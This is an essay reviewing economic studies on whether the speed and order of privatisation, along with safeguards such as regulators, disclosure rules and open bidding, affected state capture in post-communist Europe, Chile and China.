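Urzúa and colleagues suggest two reasons why these owners kept investing in politics. A new government might take away advantages they had gained, such as public contracts, so lobbying was worth more to them. Lobbying may also have been cheaper for them, because Pinochet remained head of the army until 1998 and then became a senator for life.

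Connected buyers may simply have chosen firms that were already political. To test this, the researchers looked at the 18 firms whose boards had ties to the regime before privatisation. Those earlier ties did not explain the extra loans or the fall in share prices, while the buyers' ties did. But buyers may have known things about the firms that the researchers couldn't observe, so the study can't establish whether privatisation created politically active companies or helped existing ones survive. With only 50 firms, the exact size of each gap is also uncertain.

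Chile sold its firms more slowly than Russia did, in two waves over roughly 15 years, so lasting influence doesn't require a fast transfer. Compared with the 1970s, prices in the 1980s were further below book value, and part of the regime's aim by then was to win business support before the referendum. A government that may soon lose power has reason both to hurry and to favour its friends, and the study does not separate the two.

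Speed can still strengthen early winners, who may make large fortunes before a country has rules on campaign money or on officials who move into business. Rivals and consumer groups also have less time to organise. But it takes time to turn money into political power. Russia's oligarchs had little success at first, and the Chilean firms needed more than a decade to build their ties with the new government.

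## Was speed itself the cause?

Speed alone probably did not cause the capture. Some of the countries that went furthest with market reform in the early 1990s had moved very fast, yet as a group they generally did better than those that stopped halfway. The worst capture tended to occur where governments freed prices and privatised firms but were slow to build courts, regulators and competition rules. It is hard to prove that this delay caused the capture, though, because people who have already captured a government can also prolong the delay.

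Part of the difficulty is that "fast" can mean starting early, finishing within a short time, or privatising faster than the government builds the institutions that should check the new owners. Whether Poland or Russia was faster depends on which meaning is used. Poland started early, freeing most prices in January 1990, but took many years to sell its large firms. Russia started two years later, then gave away much of its industry in less than two years, with few controls on what the new owners could do with it.

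### The debate over shock therapy

The Western economists who advised post-communist governments mostly favoured shock therapy, which meant freeing prices and trade, bringing down inflation and privatising state firms as soon as possible. They thought a half-reformed economy encouraged theft, because managers could keep exploiting the gap between controlled and free prices and stripping assets from firms the state still owned.

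Reformers also expected the public's patience to run out. *Mass Privatization, State Capacity, and Economic Growth in Post-Communist Countries* (Hamm, King and Stuckler, 2012) quotes the American economist Jeffrey Sachs, who in 1992 called privatisation "urgent and politically vulnerable". They expected managers and workers in state firms to organise to stop it once the first enthusiasm had passed. Chubais hurried Russia's voucher programme for much the same reason.

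The economist Anders Åslund, who advised the Russian and Ukrainian governments, still held this view a decade later, writing that "no country has suffered from too radical reforms". He blamed corruption on elites who had slowed reform to profit from the delay. In his account, Ukraine's slowness to privatise left more of its firms in the hands of their managers, while Belarus hardly privatised at all and became a dictatorship with a state-controlled economy. But the dictatorship may instead be the reason Belarus privatised so little.

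Critics of shock therapy, often called gradualists, held that markets need law and regulators first. Joseph Stiglitz made the best-known version of this case in his paper *Whither Reform?*. As Hamm and colleagues summarise it, privatising first left the new owners free to strip their firms, and freeing the movement of capital at the same time made it easy to send the proceeds abroad. Another gradualist, Vladimir Popov, argued that a sudden end to subsidies and price controls ruined firms that could have adapted with more time. Gradualists also pointed to China, which freed its markets step by step and grew quickly.

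Some supporters of rapid privatisation later moderated their views, including Milton Friedman, who concluded that "the rule of law is probably more basic than privatization". It remains unclear whether governments should have waited, because that depends on what they would have done with the time. Gradualists expected them to build institutions, while shock therapists expected the people who profited from the delay to block those institutions.

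### Who blocks reform, the losers or the winners?

Hellman's *Winners Take All* (1998) examined who had actually obstructed reform. The usual view at the time rested on the J-curve, a graph on which living standards first fall and later rise above their starting point. On this view, people who lost jobs and savings would vote out the reformers before the gains arrived, which could take years. Many experts therefore advised governments to shield themselves from voters until the worst was over.

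Hellman noticed that the most serious resistance came from people who had already done well. Managers who had become owners opposed rules that would stop them stripping their firms of assets. Bankers who made money from financial distortions opposed measures to lower inflation, and local officials kept new competitors out of their regions. These people wanted to leave the reforms unfinished, but had no wish to bring back central planning.

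Suppose a trader makes $30 million a year by buying oil at a controlled domestic price and selling it abroad. Freeing the price would make the country $200 million a year better off, but the trader's share would be only $1 million. The trader will gladly spend a few million a year on politicians to keep the price control. Hellman called the result a partial reform equilibrium, in which a country stays half-reformed because the people with the most influence prefer it that way.

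To test this, Hellman used a World Bank index to sort the countries into four groups by how far each had freed its prices and foreign trade and opened its markets to private firms. He left out six countries affected by war. The five advanced reformers were the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia.

| Group | GDP in 1994 as a share of 1989 | Rise in income inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
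|---|---|---|
| Advanced reformers | 83% | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65% | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57% | 53% |
| Slow reformers | 72% | 30% |

The countries in the middle did worst on both measures. In Russia, inequality doubled, and the share of income going to the richest fifth rose by 20 percentage points. The two intermediate groups had also reformed most unevenly. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) had scored each country from 1 to 4 on nine aspects of reform, including privatisation, competition policy and law, and Hellman found that these scores varied most within countries in those two groups.

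Voters threatened reform much less than the J-curve implied. They removed reforming governments in six of the 11 countries in the top two groups, but only Bulgaria and Slovakia then fell on the World Bank's index, and only slightly. Countries with more political rights had generally reformed further (correlation 0.78). Hellman concluded that governments should include the losers in decisions, because the losers could restrain the winners.

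Hellman warned that these figures don't prove cause and effect, and he had no direct measure of how much power the winners held. The official output figures are also doubtful. Åslund argued that communist factories had made many goods of little or no value, so a country that stopped making them looked poorer in the statistics than one that kept making them. This could explain why the slow reformers appear to have done better than the intermediate ones, but not why the advanced reformers did best.

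The groups are also weak evidence of how long reform should take. Hungary was an advanced reformer, yet its first post-communist government chose a gradual approach and could build on reforms from the communist period. Even the most radical government leaves some gaps for early winners to exploit, because it can free prices in a day but needs years to break up monopolies or create banks that can assess loan applications. Shock therapists can therefore cite Hellman to argue for finishing quickly, while gradualists can cite him to argue against privatising before the laws to govern it are in place.

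### Asking firms about capture

Hellman had inferred the winners' influence from its supposed effects. In late 1999 the World Bank and the EBRD tried to measure it by interviewing company owners and managers in 22 countries. Hellman and Kaufmann write that the survey covered 125 to 150 firms in most countries, chosen at random within quotas for size and type of ownership. The Russian sample had 550 firms.

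The interviewers asked whether the firm had been directly and significantly affected by private payments that others made to officials to influence parliament, the government, the criminal and civil courts, the central bank or political parties. Countries where more firms reported such effects scored higher for capture. The survey also identified "captor firms", which had themselves paid to shape laws and rules.

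Azerbaijan, Moldova, Russia and Ukraine had some of the highest scores. Hungary and Slovenia scored low, as Hellman's earlier work would suggest, but Slovakia scored high despite being one of his advanced reformers. Belarus and Uzbekistan also scored low, although neither had reformed much. The survey measured influence bought by private firms, so it could easily miss capture by a ruler who already controlled most of the economy. People living under a dictatorship may also have been careful about what they told interviewers.

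In high-capture countries, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms, and Hellman and Kaufmann report that captor firms were more than five times as likely to say their property rights had become more secure. This harmed other firms. Firms in high-capture countries as a whole grew at less than half the rate of those in low-capture countries, and Hellman and colleagues estimate the loss at about ten percentage points of growth over three years.

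A single survey cannot show whether buying influence made firms grow or whether growth gave them more money to spend on politicians. But if earlier growth fully explained the link, captor firms should also have outgrown their rivals in low-capture countries, where they had little advantage. Buying laws seems to have helped firms grow mainly in countries where many laws were for sale. Bribes to get around existing rules brought firms no clear benefit anywhere.

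Weak law also seems to have encouraged capture. New firms with poorly protected property rights were almost twice as likely to become captors as those with better protection. Some of the poorly protected firms were apparently paying politicians for security that working courts would have given them. Hellman and colleagues estimate that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could lower a country's capture score by 15 to 30 percentage points.

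The high-capture countries had made some progress in freeing markets and selling firms, but were much slower to build supporting institutions. This fits the idea that privatisation moved faster than the law. But by 1999 most of these countries had been privatising for years, so the captors could have caused the delay as well as benefited from it.

### Did mass privatisation weaken the state?

Hamm and colleagues blame a particular policy, mass privatisation, which gave citizens and employees shares in thousands of firms for little or nothing. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if its programme covered at least a quarter of its large firms. *The Governance Grenade* (King and Hamm, 2008), an earlier version of the research, lists 12 such countries, including Russia, Ukraine, Latvia and the Czech Republic.

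Their explanation starts with the government's budget. A state that gives its firms away loses their profits at once. It hopes to collect taxes from the new owners instead, but thousands of small shareholders can't supervise a manager or pay to modernise a factory. Many of these firms fell back on barter, which is hard to tax, and stopped paying what they owed. The government could then no longer pay its officials properly, so they became easier to bribe and less able to enforce the rules the new owners needed.

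After adjusting for other differences, government spending from 1990 to 2000 was about 20 percent lower in mass-privatising countries than elsewhere, and GDP per person was more than 16 percent lower. Freeing prices had a negative effect of similar size. Firms in mass-privatising countries were also more likely to call the government inefficient, to say it would not protect their property, and to report unofficial payments to officials. These payments are closer to administrative corruption than to state capture.

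Hamm and colleagues then used the 1999 survey to compare privatised firms in these countries with state-owned ones. The privatised firms were 78 percent more likely to barter, 56 percent more likely to have overdue taxes, and 41 percent less likely to have invested. Firms with foreign investors did much better and were 62 percent less likely to barter than state-owned firms. A quick sale to an owner with money and experience may therefore have quite different results from a quick giveaway.

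Hamm and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that weak states were more likely to choose mass privatisation. If weak states had chosen it because they could not manage anything more complicated, they would have done badly anyway. Of the four measures of state capacity tested, only one significantly predicted adoption, and it showed that countries with more transparent governments were more likely to choose the policy. Former Soviet republics, ethnically divided countries and recent borrowers from the International Monetary Fund were also more likely to choose it.

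When Hamm and colleagues adjusted for a country's likelihood of adopting the policy, the estimated loss of GDP rose from 16 percent to almost 43 percent. They take this as support for their case, but so large a change means the estimate depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the calculation, and the exact size of the effect is very uncertain.

Government spending also fell only in the former Soviet Union, by about 23 percent. In the other countries the effect was not statistically significant after adjustment. Mass privatisation may have done the most damage to states that were already collapsing. The comparison of firms has another weakness, because no reliable records exist of how they performed before privatisation. Hamm and colleagues cite evidence that the Czech government sold its more profitable firms first, which would make the poor results afterwards more striking. But they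 accept that they can't rule out bias in the choice of firms.

*Methods of Privatization and Economic Growth in Transition Economies* (2005) had reached the opposite conclusion. Using data from 23 countries between 1990 and 2003, it found that mass privatisation raised growth, while other methods had no significant effect. It suggested that mass privatisation helped by quickly cutting the ties between firms and the state. Its longer period probably does not explain the disagreement, since Hamm and colleagues say that adding later years did not change their results. With so few countries, a different definition or statistical method can apparently reverse the result.

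In *Growth, Initial Conditions, Law and Speed of Privatization in Transition Countries*, Godoy and Stiglitz looked more directly at how quickly countries privatised. They used six more years of data to retest the findings of mid-1990s studies, which had mostly favoured speed. According to the World Bank's *The failure of shock privatization?*, they found that faster privatisation went with slower growth, and that legal institutions were very important.

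### Voters and divided politics

If winners rather than losers were the main obstacle, democracies should have reformed more successfully than dictatorships, even when unemployment was high. Slantchev tested this in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions* (2005) with data from 25 countries up to 1999. He judged reform by two results, inflation and the change in GDP per person since 1987.

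Democracies did better on both inflation and growth. For a typical country with 10 percent unemployment, the model predicts inflation of about 55 percent in a democracy and more than 110 percent in a dictatorship. It predicts GDP per person about 24 percent below its 1987 level in the democracy and 32 percent below in the dictatorship. Higher unemployment went with lower inflation and better growth, the reverse of what the J-curve predicts. Governments that lasted longer did somewhat better, as the J-curve predicts, but mainly in dictatorships, where voters mattered least.

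Slantchev could not measure the winners' influence, which often works through personal contacts and leaves no record. His results are therefore better evidence that the losers did not stop reform than that the winners did. The finding on unemployment also has another possible explanation, since high unemployment may be a sign that a government has already stopped propping up loss-making factories, which may itself make the country grow faster.

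In *Building States and Markets After Communism*, Frye points out that Hellman's theory does not explain why politicians begin reforms. His own explanation is political polarisation, which he measures as the distance on economic policy between the president or prime minister and the largest opposition group. If the two are far apart, an election could overturn the whole system.

A Russian factory owner in the early 1990s could reasonably expect the Communists to return to power within a few years, so he put off buying new machinery. When many owners do this, the government collects less tax and has less to spend on pensions and public wages. It then turns to businesses for support, offering them cheap property, tax breaks and weak regulation. In Poland, the former Communists had become social democrats who accepted a market economy, so owners could invest without worrying much about the next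 election, and the government had the revenue to pay for both regulators and pensions.

Frye's theory also covers slow reformers. In Bulgaria in 1995, a Socialist government faced a strong right-wing opposition. It privatised slowly, but its regulators were weak and it still gave firms tax breaks. Moving slowly did not produce better institutions, because the government had little to gain from building them.

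Hellman argues that businesses that profit from the gap between markets and institutions prevent politicians from closing it, while Frye argues that politicians create the gap to win businesses over. Both can be true of the same country. In loans for shares, a banker proposed the scheme, and a government that feared losing the next election accepted it.

To rule out reform as the cause of the polarisation, Frye took his starting measure from the first post-communist election, before the reforms began. Later, reform and polarisation may have influenced each other. Countries where inequality rose sharply in the early 1990s remained polarised for years, so the early winners' gains may have deepened the divisions that then held back regulation.

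### Which kind of speed, and what else could explain the results?

The studies measure different things, and some of them don't measure speed at all.

| Research | What it compares | Closest meaning of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | How far and how evenly countries had reformed by 1994 | Outrunning institutions |
| Survey of 1999 | Capture reported by firms, alongside the EBRD's scores for reform | Outrunning institutions |
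| Hamm and colleagues | Countries with and without a large mass privatisation | Short duration, mixed up with the method |
| Godoy and Stiglitz | How quickly countries privatised, and their legal institutions | Short duration |
| Slantchev | Democracy, unemployment and how long governments lasted | None |
| Frye | The total amount of reform, and the balance between freeing markets and building institutions | Outrunning institutions |

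None of these studies isolates the effect of starting early, and the measures of institutions falling behind are rough. Hellman's score for uneven reform rises whenever some reforms get ahead of others, no matter which ones. It also relies on EBRD staff's judgement, and Hamm and colleagues cite evidence that the bank rated countries as better privatisers when their economies were already doing well. If staff did the same with their other scores, successful countries would look more thoroughly reformed than they were.

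A bigger problem is that a captured government can set the pace of its own reforms. Businessmen who expect to buy state firms cheaply want a quick sale and a slow start for the regulator. If they get both, a researcher will find that capture goes together with fast sales and weak regulators, even though the capture came first. A slower sale would not have solved this, because the same people would have influenced it too.

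Countries also began in different positions. The Czech Republic was one of the richest in the region, had little foreign debt, had experience with private property and contract law from before communism, and shared a border with Germany. Its neighbours in central Europe had some of the same advantages, as well as the prospect of joining the European Union. Moldova had few of these advantages. Havrylyshyn's (2001) review of the first decade of research, *Recovery and Growth in Transition*, found that starting conditions and institutions mattered for growth, but that studies disagreed about the importance of particular reforms. With about 25 countries, and so many advantages concentrated in the same few, statistical adjustment can only partly separate the effect of speed from the effects of starting conditions.

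Comparing neighbours avoids some of these problems. Estonia and Latvia are both small Baltic states that left the Soviet Union in 1991 and reformed early, but King and Hamm count only Latvia as a mass privatiser. Between 1989 and 2003, GDP per person rose by about 10 percent in Estonia and fell by about 10 percent in Latvia. Estonia also scored much better on the security of property rights, and its firms reported far less capture. Both countries had moved quickly, so an early start can't explain these differences.

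The Czech Republic and Slovakia, one country until 1993, offer some evidence against speed as the cause. King and Hamm count the Czech Republic as a mass privatiser but not Slovakia, yet Slovak firms reported more capture, and GDP per person grew by almost the same amount in both countries. The comparison is imperfect because Slovakia had taken part in the first round of voucher privatisation before the split. Its government then cancelled the second round and sold firms one at a time, often cheaply and to political allies.

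## Which order of steps limited capture?

If speed alone doesn't explain capture, the order of the steps might. A government can set up a regulator or let in competitors before it sells a monopoly. It can also start with a small, reversible step, or keep the old system running while a new one grows beside it. The evidence is strongest for setting up the regulator first, though most of those studies measure investment and service rather than capture. China ran two systems side by side, and its officials made large profits from the gap between them.

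### A regulator or competitors before the sale

Suppose a state telephone monopoly is worth 200 to an owner who can charge what they like, but only 100 if a regulator limits its prices. The government sells it now and promises to create the regulator later. Investors who think there is an even chance that the government will keep its promise will pay about 150. The new owner then gains 100 if the regulator is never created, and can spend part of that on preventing its creation. An owner who buys under an existing regulator has just as much to gain from weakening it, but must overcome an agency that already has staff and legal powers. They also can't complain that regulation has taken away something they paid for.

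Much of the research on the order of steps concerns telecommunications. *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (Wallsten, 1999) compared 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. Privatisation alone was associated with fewer phone lines per person and less capacity to connect customers, while privatisation combined with an independent regulator was associated with more capacity. *Does sequencing matter?* (Wallsten, 2002) found that countries that set up a regulator before privatising had more investment afterwards, and more fixed and mobile phones per person, than countries that did not.

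Investors also paid more for phone companies when the government set up a regulator before the sale. Wallsten attributes this to buyers wanting a discount when they don't know what the rules will be, so a government may not lose revenue by regulating first. But a high price isn't always good for the public, because a government can also raise it by promising the buyer a temporary monopoly, which may delay better service (Wallsten 2000).

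Zhang, Parker and Kirkpatrick (2004) say in *Competition, Regulation and Privatisation of Electricity Generation in Developing Countries* that Wallsten's test of the order of steps covered 197 countries between 1985 and 1999. They ran a similar test on 25 developing countries that had privatised at least some of their power generation by 2001. The table shows the estimated gain from each order after adjusting for income, urbanisation and other differences.

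| Outcome | Regulator before sale | Competition before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated per person | +6.4% | +6.0% |
| Generating capacity per person | +4.5% | +4.7% |
| Use of existing capacity | +4.1%, not statistically significant | +5.0% |
| Electricity generated per worker | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The effect of a regulator on capacity use became significant when the researchers allowed a year for it to appear. The results for competition are statistically weaker than the first two results for regulation. Privatisation, regulation and competition each had no clear effect on their own, which suggests the order mattered more than any single reform.

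These gains are plausible, but they rest on very few countries. By the study's dates, only eight of the 25 countries clearly set up a regulator in an earlier year than the sale, and seven of those were in Latin America. Two of the eight, Nicaragua and South Africa, privatised only in 2001, the last year of the data. Five countries clearly introduced competition before the sale, but four of them also had a regulator before it, so it is hard to tell whether competition or the regulator made the difference.

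Zhang and colleagues also warn that governments may sell their worst power companies in a hurry and take longer to sell the better ones, which leaves time to set up a regulator first. The better companies might have done well even if they had been sold before the regulator was set up.

More electricity doesn't necessarily mean less capture, either. A company can build plenty of power stations and still persuade a friendly regulator to let it overcharge for them.

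### What happened to contracts without a regulator

Changes to contracts come closer to measuring capture. Many Latin American governments kept ownership of their water networks and roads but granted concessions, which let a private company run a service for a fixed period. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) covers more than 1,000 concessions from 1985 to 2000. Most companies won their concession in an auction, for example by offering to charge customers the least. Afterwards they could ask the government for better terms, with no rival bidding against them. Such an auction may select the company that is best at renegotiating rather than the one that can provide the service most cheaply.

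Companies and governments renegotiated 61 percent of concessions where there was no regulatory body, but only 17 percent where there was one. On average they did so 2.2 years after the award, although the contracts were meant to last 15 to 30 years. The new terms usually favored the companies. Prices rose in 62 percent of renegotiations and fell in 19 percent, and in 69 percent the company got more time to make the investments it had promised.

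Guasch's comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the concessions. Renegotiation was more common in water (74 percent) than in electricity (10 percent), so part of the gap could reflect which industries had regulators. Some renegotiations were also reasonable, since a currency crash can ruin an honest operator, and governments asked for about a quarter of all renegotiations.

A low rate of renegotiation can hide capture that happened before the contract was signed. Outside telecommunications, companies that had negotiated privately with the government reopened only 8 percent of their concessions, compared with 46 percent for auction winners. Guasch thinks this was because they had already obtained much more favourable terms.

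Two further studies support the case for regulators. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2005), in *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, studied renegotiations that governments had started. They again found that having a regulator in place when awarding a concession helped, and that good regulation mattered most where governance was weak and politicians were opportunistic. Wren-Lewis (2013), in *Do Infrastructure Reforms Reduce the Effect of Corruption?*, studied 153 electricity distributors in 18 countries in the region. Output per worker was lower where corruption was higher, but less so where an independent regulator existed. Wren-Lewis didn't test whether the regulator had to come before the sale.

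Private companies can also capture the new regulator. The Paris School of Economics paper *Do reform sequences affect the telecommunications sector?* (2018) attributes a rise in fixed-line prices in the Middle East and North Africa partly to such capture and partly to the end of subsidies. Fragile institutions and the difficulty of fighting corruption made capture easier. The World Bank has advised governments to set up a regulator well before privatisation, with its own finances and the means to enforce its decisions. It also recommends giving the agency fewer decisions to make where skilled staff are scarce. A price rule simple enough for the agency to enforce may be safer than one that only the company understands.

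### Small steps that a government can undo

*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models reform in countries where nobody can be sure whether it will work or who will gain. It argues that a gradual programme may be easier to start than one introduced all at once.

Suppose a country is considering two reforms. It could let private firms compete with state factories, and it could close the factories that can't keep up. Together, the reforms are equally likely to leave a typical voter 50 better off or 70 worse off. That is an average loss of 10, so voters reject the package.

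Now suppose the government introduces competition alone. This leaves the voter 5 worse off, but it shows whether the full reform would succeed. If it would, the government closes the failing factories and the voter ends up 45 better off. If it wouldn't, the government cancels the first reform, which takes away another 10 and leaves the voter 15 worse off in total. The average is now a gain of 15. Voters will accept the trial, even though they are no more optimistic than before, because they can stop after the first reform.

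The trial is worthwhile only if voters learn something from it about the rest of the programme. Otherwise, they face the same bad odds as before and have lost 5. The loss from undoing one reform must also be much smaller than the loss from undoing two. If the government could cancel the whole package at a loss of 10, voters would gain 20 on average by trying everything at once.

Dewatripont and Roland also argue that the early steps should create supporters for the later ones. But early steps can create opponents too, like Hellman's early winners, who may block the second reform even when the trial has gone well. A government may also sincerely plan the second step but no longer want to take it when the time comes. Tommasi (1995), in *Economic reforms and political constraints*, calls this the time inconsistency of gradual sequencing.

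Some evidence suggests that small steps help growth. *On the speed of economic reform* simulated fast and slow reform using estimates from post-communist countries, and found that even a fairly small risk of reversal favoured gradualism. New reforms reduced growth at first, while reforms already in place raised it and attracted foreign investment. But these results are weak evidence about who received the gains.

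The case that small steps limit capture is therefore mostly theoretical. A trial could expose self-dealing before it spreads to the rest of the economy, but insiders who know they are in a trial may behave well until it ends, and they may have helped choose which firms take part. Some steps are also much easier to undo than others. A government can cancel a pilot scheme fairly easily, but it would find it much harder to take back a company after its owners have moved the money abroad.

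When reforms are easy to undo, an honest government can cancel a failed experiment, but a captured one can just as easily cancel a new disclosure rule. Reformers therefore usually want their changes to become permanent eventually. According to *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, supporters of rapid reform hoped to achieve this by constraining the next government, while gradualists hoped to do it by winning more support at each stage.

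### China's two sets of prices

In the 1980s China let a market grow beside its planned economy, an arrangement economists call the dual-track system. State factories still had to deliver a quota of goods to the state at a low plan price, and they received some of their materials at plan prices in return. They could sell anything they made beyond the quota. At first the government limited the price of this extra output to 20 percent above the plan price, but lifted the limit on 1 January 1985.

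Lau, Qian and Roland argue in *Reform without Losers* (2000) that such a system can make an economy efficient without making anyone worse off. Suppose a steel plant must deliver 80 tons to a bicycle factory at 1,000 yuan a ton. If the government frees the price and it rises to 1,340 yuan, the bicycle factory has to pay 27,200 yuan more for its steel, so it has good reason to oppose the reform.

Under the dual-track system, the bicycle factory still gets its 80 tons at the old price. The plant can make another 20 tons at a cost of 1,200 yuan a ton, and now does so because other buyers will pay 1,340. The plant gains 2,800 yuan and the bicycle factory loses nothing. The quota is in effect a fixed payment from the plant to the factory, so it doesn't affect whether the plant makes one more ton.

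Dual-track reform works only if the state keeps enforcing the plan. *Dual Track Reforms* (2005) argues that the method keeps its appeal only where the government already controlled both prices and quantities, as China's did. It would be much harder to use where the government had set prices but not how much each buyer could buy.

### Official profiteering

Officials who distributed goods under the plan could make large profits by selling them on the market instead. In 1989 a ton of coal cost about 42 yuan under the plan and 153 on the market. Chinese journalists called this trade *guandao*, or official profiteering. Soviet factory directors had exploited a similar price gap through cooperatives.

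*Corruption during the Economic Transition in China* (Li, 2001) explains how the officials made the steel resales look legal. Authorised resellers could add only a small markup, so officials set up chains of "briefcase companies", which owned little more than business cards and a company seal. Each company bought the steel from the one before and added its own markup. If each added 5 percent, six markups would raise the price from 1,000 yuan to 1,340. The supply bureau's books still balanced because it had recorded its sale to the first company as part of the plan.

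An auditor who checked only the bureau would have found nothing wrong. Li used a survey of 769 state firms to compare how much they delivered to the plan with how much users received at plan prices. Li estimated that officials diverted about 17 percent of plan goods in 1985, 37 percent in 1988 and 33 percent in 1989.

These figures are rough. The survey didn't cover every type of user, so Li filled the gaps with data on how industries' output was distributed in 1997, when the plan had almost disappeared. A separate calculation for steel, based on national statistics, gives a minimum of 13 percent for 1989. Some of the apparent increase after 1985 may also be due to diversion becoming easier to detect. Before then, officials often took favours instead of money, and the buyer recorded the purchase at the plan price.

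Diversion had started before the government freed market prices. Even in the early 1980s, quotas tended to be larger when plan prices were lower. An official who wanted steel to resell would have reason to do this, but a planner who needed enough steel for a certain number of trucks would not. Li therefore blames the plan itself, but accepts that the market made the profits easier to collect.

Most of this was administrative corruption rather than state capture, because officials broke the rules instead of writing them. But an official who raises a quota to resell the goods is also changing the plan for private gain. Diversion also left some factories worse off. If 40 of the bicycle factory's 80 tons are diverted, the factory has to replace them at the market price, which costs it 13,600 yuan. Li thinks the system may still have made the economy more efficient, since the goods went to buyers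 who would pay more, but officials reputedly took most of the gain.

Closing the gap was difficult. In May 1988 Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, announced that the government would "run the gauntlet on price reform", according to Caixin Global's *How Deng's Drama Unfolded (Part 2)* (2019). By October the leadership had given priority to fighting inflation (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The following spring, the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square demanded democratic reform and an end to corruption. The government suppressed the protests and began an anti-corruption campaign. It gradually phased out industrial planning during the 1990s, which ended the halfway stage after many officials had profited from it.

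### How strong is the evidence on capture?

| Order of steps | Type of evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator before sale | Fairly direct for concessions, indirect for phones and electricity | Companies and governments reopened far fewer contracts where a regulator existed. |
| Competition before sale | Indirect | Countries generated more electricity and used their power stations better. |
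| Small, reversible steps | Theoretical, with some evidence on growth | A trial can make reform acceptable, but early winners may stop it halfway. |
| New system beside the old | Theoretical on avoiding losers, direct on corruption | Officials diverted a large share of the goods that were meant to protect the losers. |

Passing a law to create a regulator is not enough. Zhang and colleagues had to count any agency that a government described as outside a ministry's control, although some had little real independence. An agency could meet that definition but lack the money, staff or access to the company's accounts that it needs to restrain the new owner.

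## Which safeguards limited capture?

Of the safeguards governments have tried, disclosure rules enforced by an active securities regulator have the strongest evidence. These rules need to be in place before shares start trading. Open bidding and a strong parliamentary opposition also seem to have limited capture. Publishing data on government purchases had smaller and less certain effects, but a government can start doing it at any time. The European Union obtained reforms from countries that wanted to join, but had much less influence over them after they joined.

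### Disclosure and an active regulator

*Coase versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) compared Poland with the Czech Republic. Both had reformed quickly, and their courts were about equally weak. In a 1996 survey on the fair administration of justice, the Czech Republic scored 2.93 out of 6 and Poland 2.92. But their stock market rules were very different.

The managers of the Czech voucher funds controlled large blocks of shares that belonged to other people. Some used this control for tunnelling, which means moving a firm's assets or profits to the people who control it, at the expense of its other shareholders.

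Suppose a fund holds 100 million crowns' worth of shares in a glassworks. The managers of the fund and the managers of the glassworks set up a company abroad, which they own together. The fund sells the shares to this company for 40 million, so the citizens who invested in the fund lose 60 million. The glassworks then sells its glass to the same company well below the market price, and the company resells it at a profit. That takes money from the glassworks' other shareholders.

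Polish law made each step of such a scheme harder.

| Step | Czech rules in the mid-1990s | Polish rules |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the shares cheaply | Owners could trade off the exchange at any price. | Trades had to take place on an exchange. |
| Hiding the buyer | Large shareholders did not have to identify themselves. | Shareholders had to declare their stakes on reaching 10 percent and several higher levels. |
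| Taking control | The buyer owed the other shareholders nothing. | A buyer who passed 50 percent had to offer to buy the remaining shares. |
| Moving profits out | Companies published results once a year. | Companies reported every month. |

Poland also had an independent securities commission, while the Czech government left supervision to an office in its finance ministry. Glaeser and colleagues argue that a specialised regulator can partly make up for weak courts. A judge gains little from spending weeks on a company's accounts, but an agency whose only job is to police the market has good reason to, and disclosure makes the work easier. The Polish commission concentrated on brokers and custodian banks (which hold a fund's assets), because there were fairly few of them and they needed its permission to operate. A firm it punished had to go to court to appeal, so court delays now hurt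 the offender.

The commission used these powers in 1994. It found that the brokerage arm of Bank Śląski had favoured insiders when allocating shares in the bank's privatisation, and it took away the broker's licence although the Ministry of Finance objected.

By the end of 1995 the Prague exchange listed about 1,700 shares, most of them rarely traded. Three years later it listed 283, only ten on its main market. The Warsaw exchange grew from nine listings in 1991 to 218 in 1998. Over that period, 136 private Polish companies sold shares to the public for the first time, while no Czech company did so in Prague. Investors were apparently unwilling to buy new shares in a market where managers could easily take the proceeds.

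Poland and the Czech Republic also differed in other ways. Poland had almost four times as many people, and its economy grew faster, so more of its companies probably wanted to raise money. It also privatised large firms more slowly and strictly limited who could run an investment fund, which gave its regulator less to supervise. Glaeser and colleagues reply that fairly few Czech funds did much of the tunnelling, so a regulator could have watched them at modest cost. The Czech market was still larger relative to the economy in 1998, at 24 percent of GDP compared with 14 percent in Poland. And the number of companies selling shares measures investors' trust in the market rather than the amount managers stole.

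Hungary is a second test of the argument. Its rules were stricter than the Czech ones and looser than the Polish ones, and five new private companies had listed there by 1998. The result fits, although three of the five were under foreign control.

Studies of reform speed often can't show whether weak rules led to capture or captors arranged the weak rules. The Czech case has less of this problem because the government set the rules before the investment funds existed. Václav Klaus, the finance minister and later prime minister, simply believed in leaving markets alone. The government began to require more disclosure in 1996 and created an independent commission in April 1998, but much of the tunnelling had already happened by then.

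A strong regulator can also do harm. *New Comparative Economics* notes that in some post-communist countries, regulation degenerated into corruption and selective abuse of new businesses.

### Open bidding and the Kryvorizhstal sale

In 2004 the Ukrainian government sold Kryvorizhstal, which made about a fifth of the country's steel, for $800 million. The buyers were Rinat Akhmetov and Viktor Pinchuk, two Ukrainian businessmen. Pinchuk was the son-in-law of the president, Leonid Kuchma. Euromoney's *Ukraine* reports that three other companies had bid more, including US Steel, which offered $1.5 billion.

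Kuchma's opponents took power after the Orange Revolution, the mass protests against a rigged presidential election later that year. A court ruled the sale illegal, and the government took back the shares in June 2005. It held a new auction that October, with a starting price of $2 billion, according to SteelOrbis' *Mittal Steel wins Kryvorizhstal tender* (2005). Two television channels showed the auction live. A rival group led by the French company Arcelor pushed the price up by more than $1 billion before Mittal Steel won with $4.8 billion, according to Dawn's *Mittal Steel buys Ukraine giant* (2005).

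The second price was six times the first, but the rigging may not explain all of the difference. If US Steel's offer was genuine, the state lost at least $700 million in 2004 by choosing the president's son-in-law over the highest bidder. The other $3.3 billion may partly reflect a stronger steel market or foreign companies' greater confidence in the new government. The $700 million alone is almost as much as the state received from the first sale, and anyone could see the loss because the rival bids were known.

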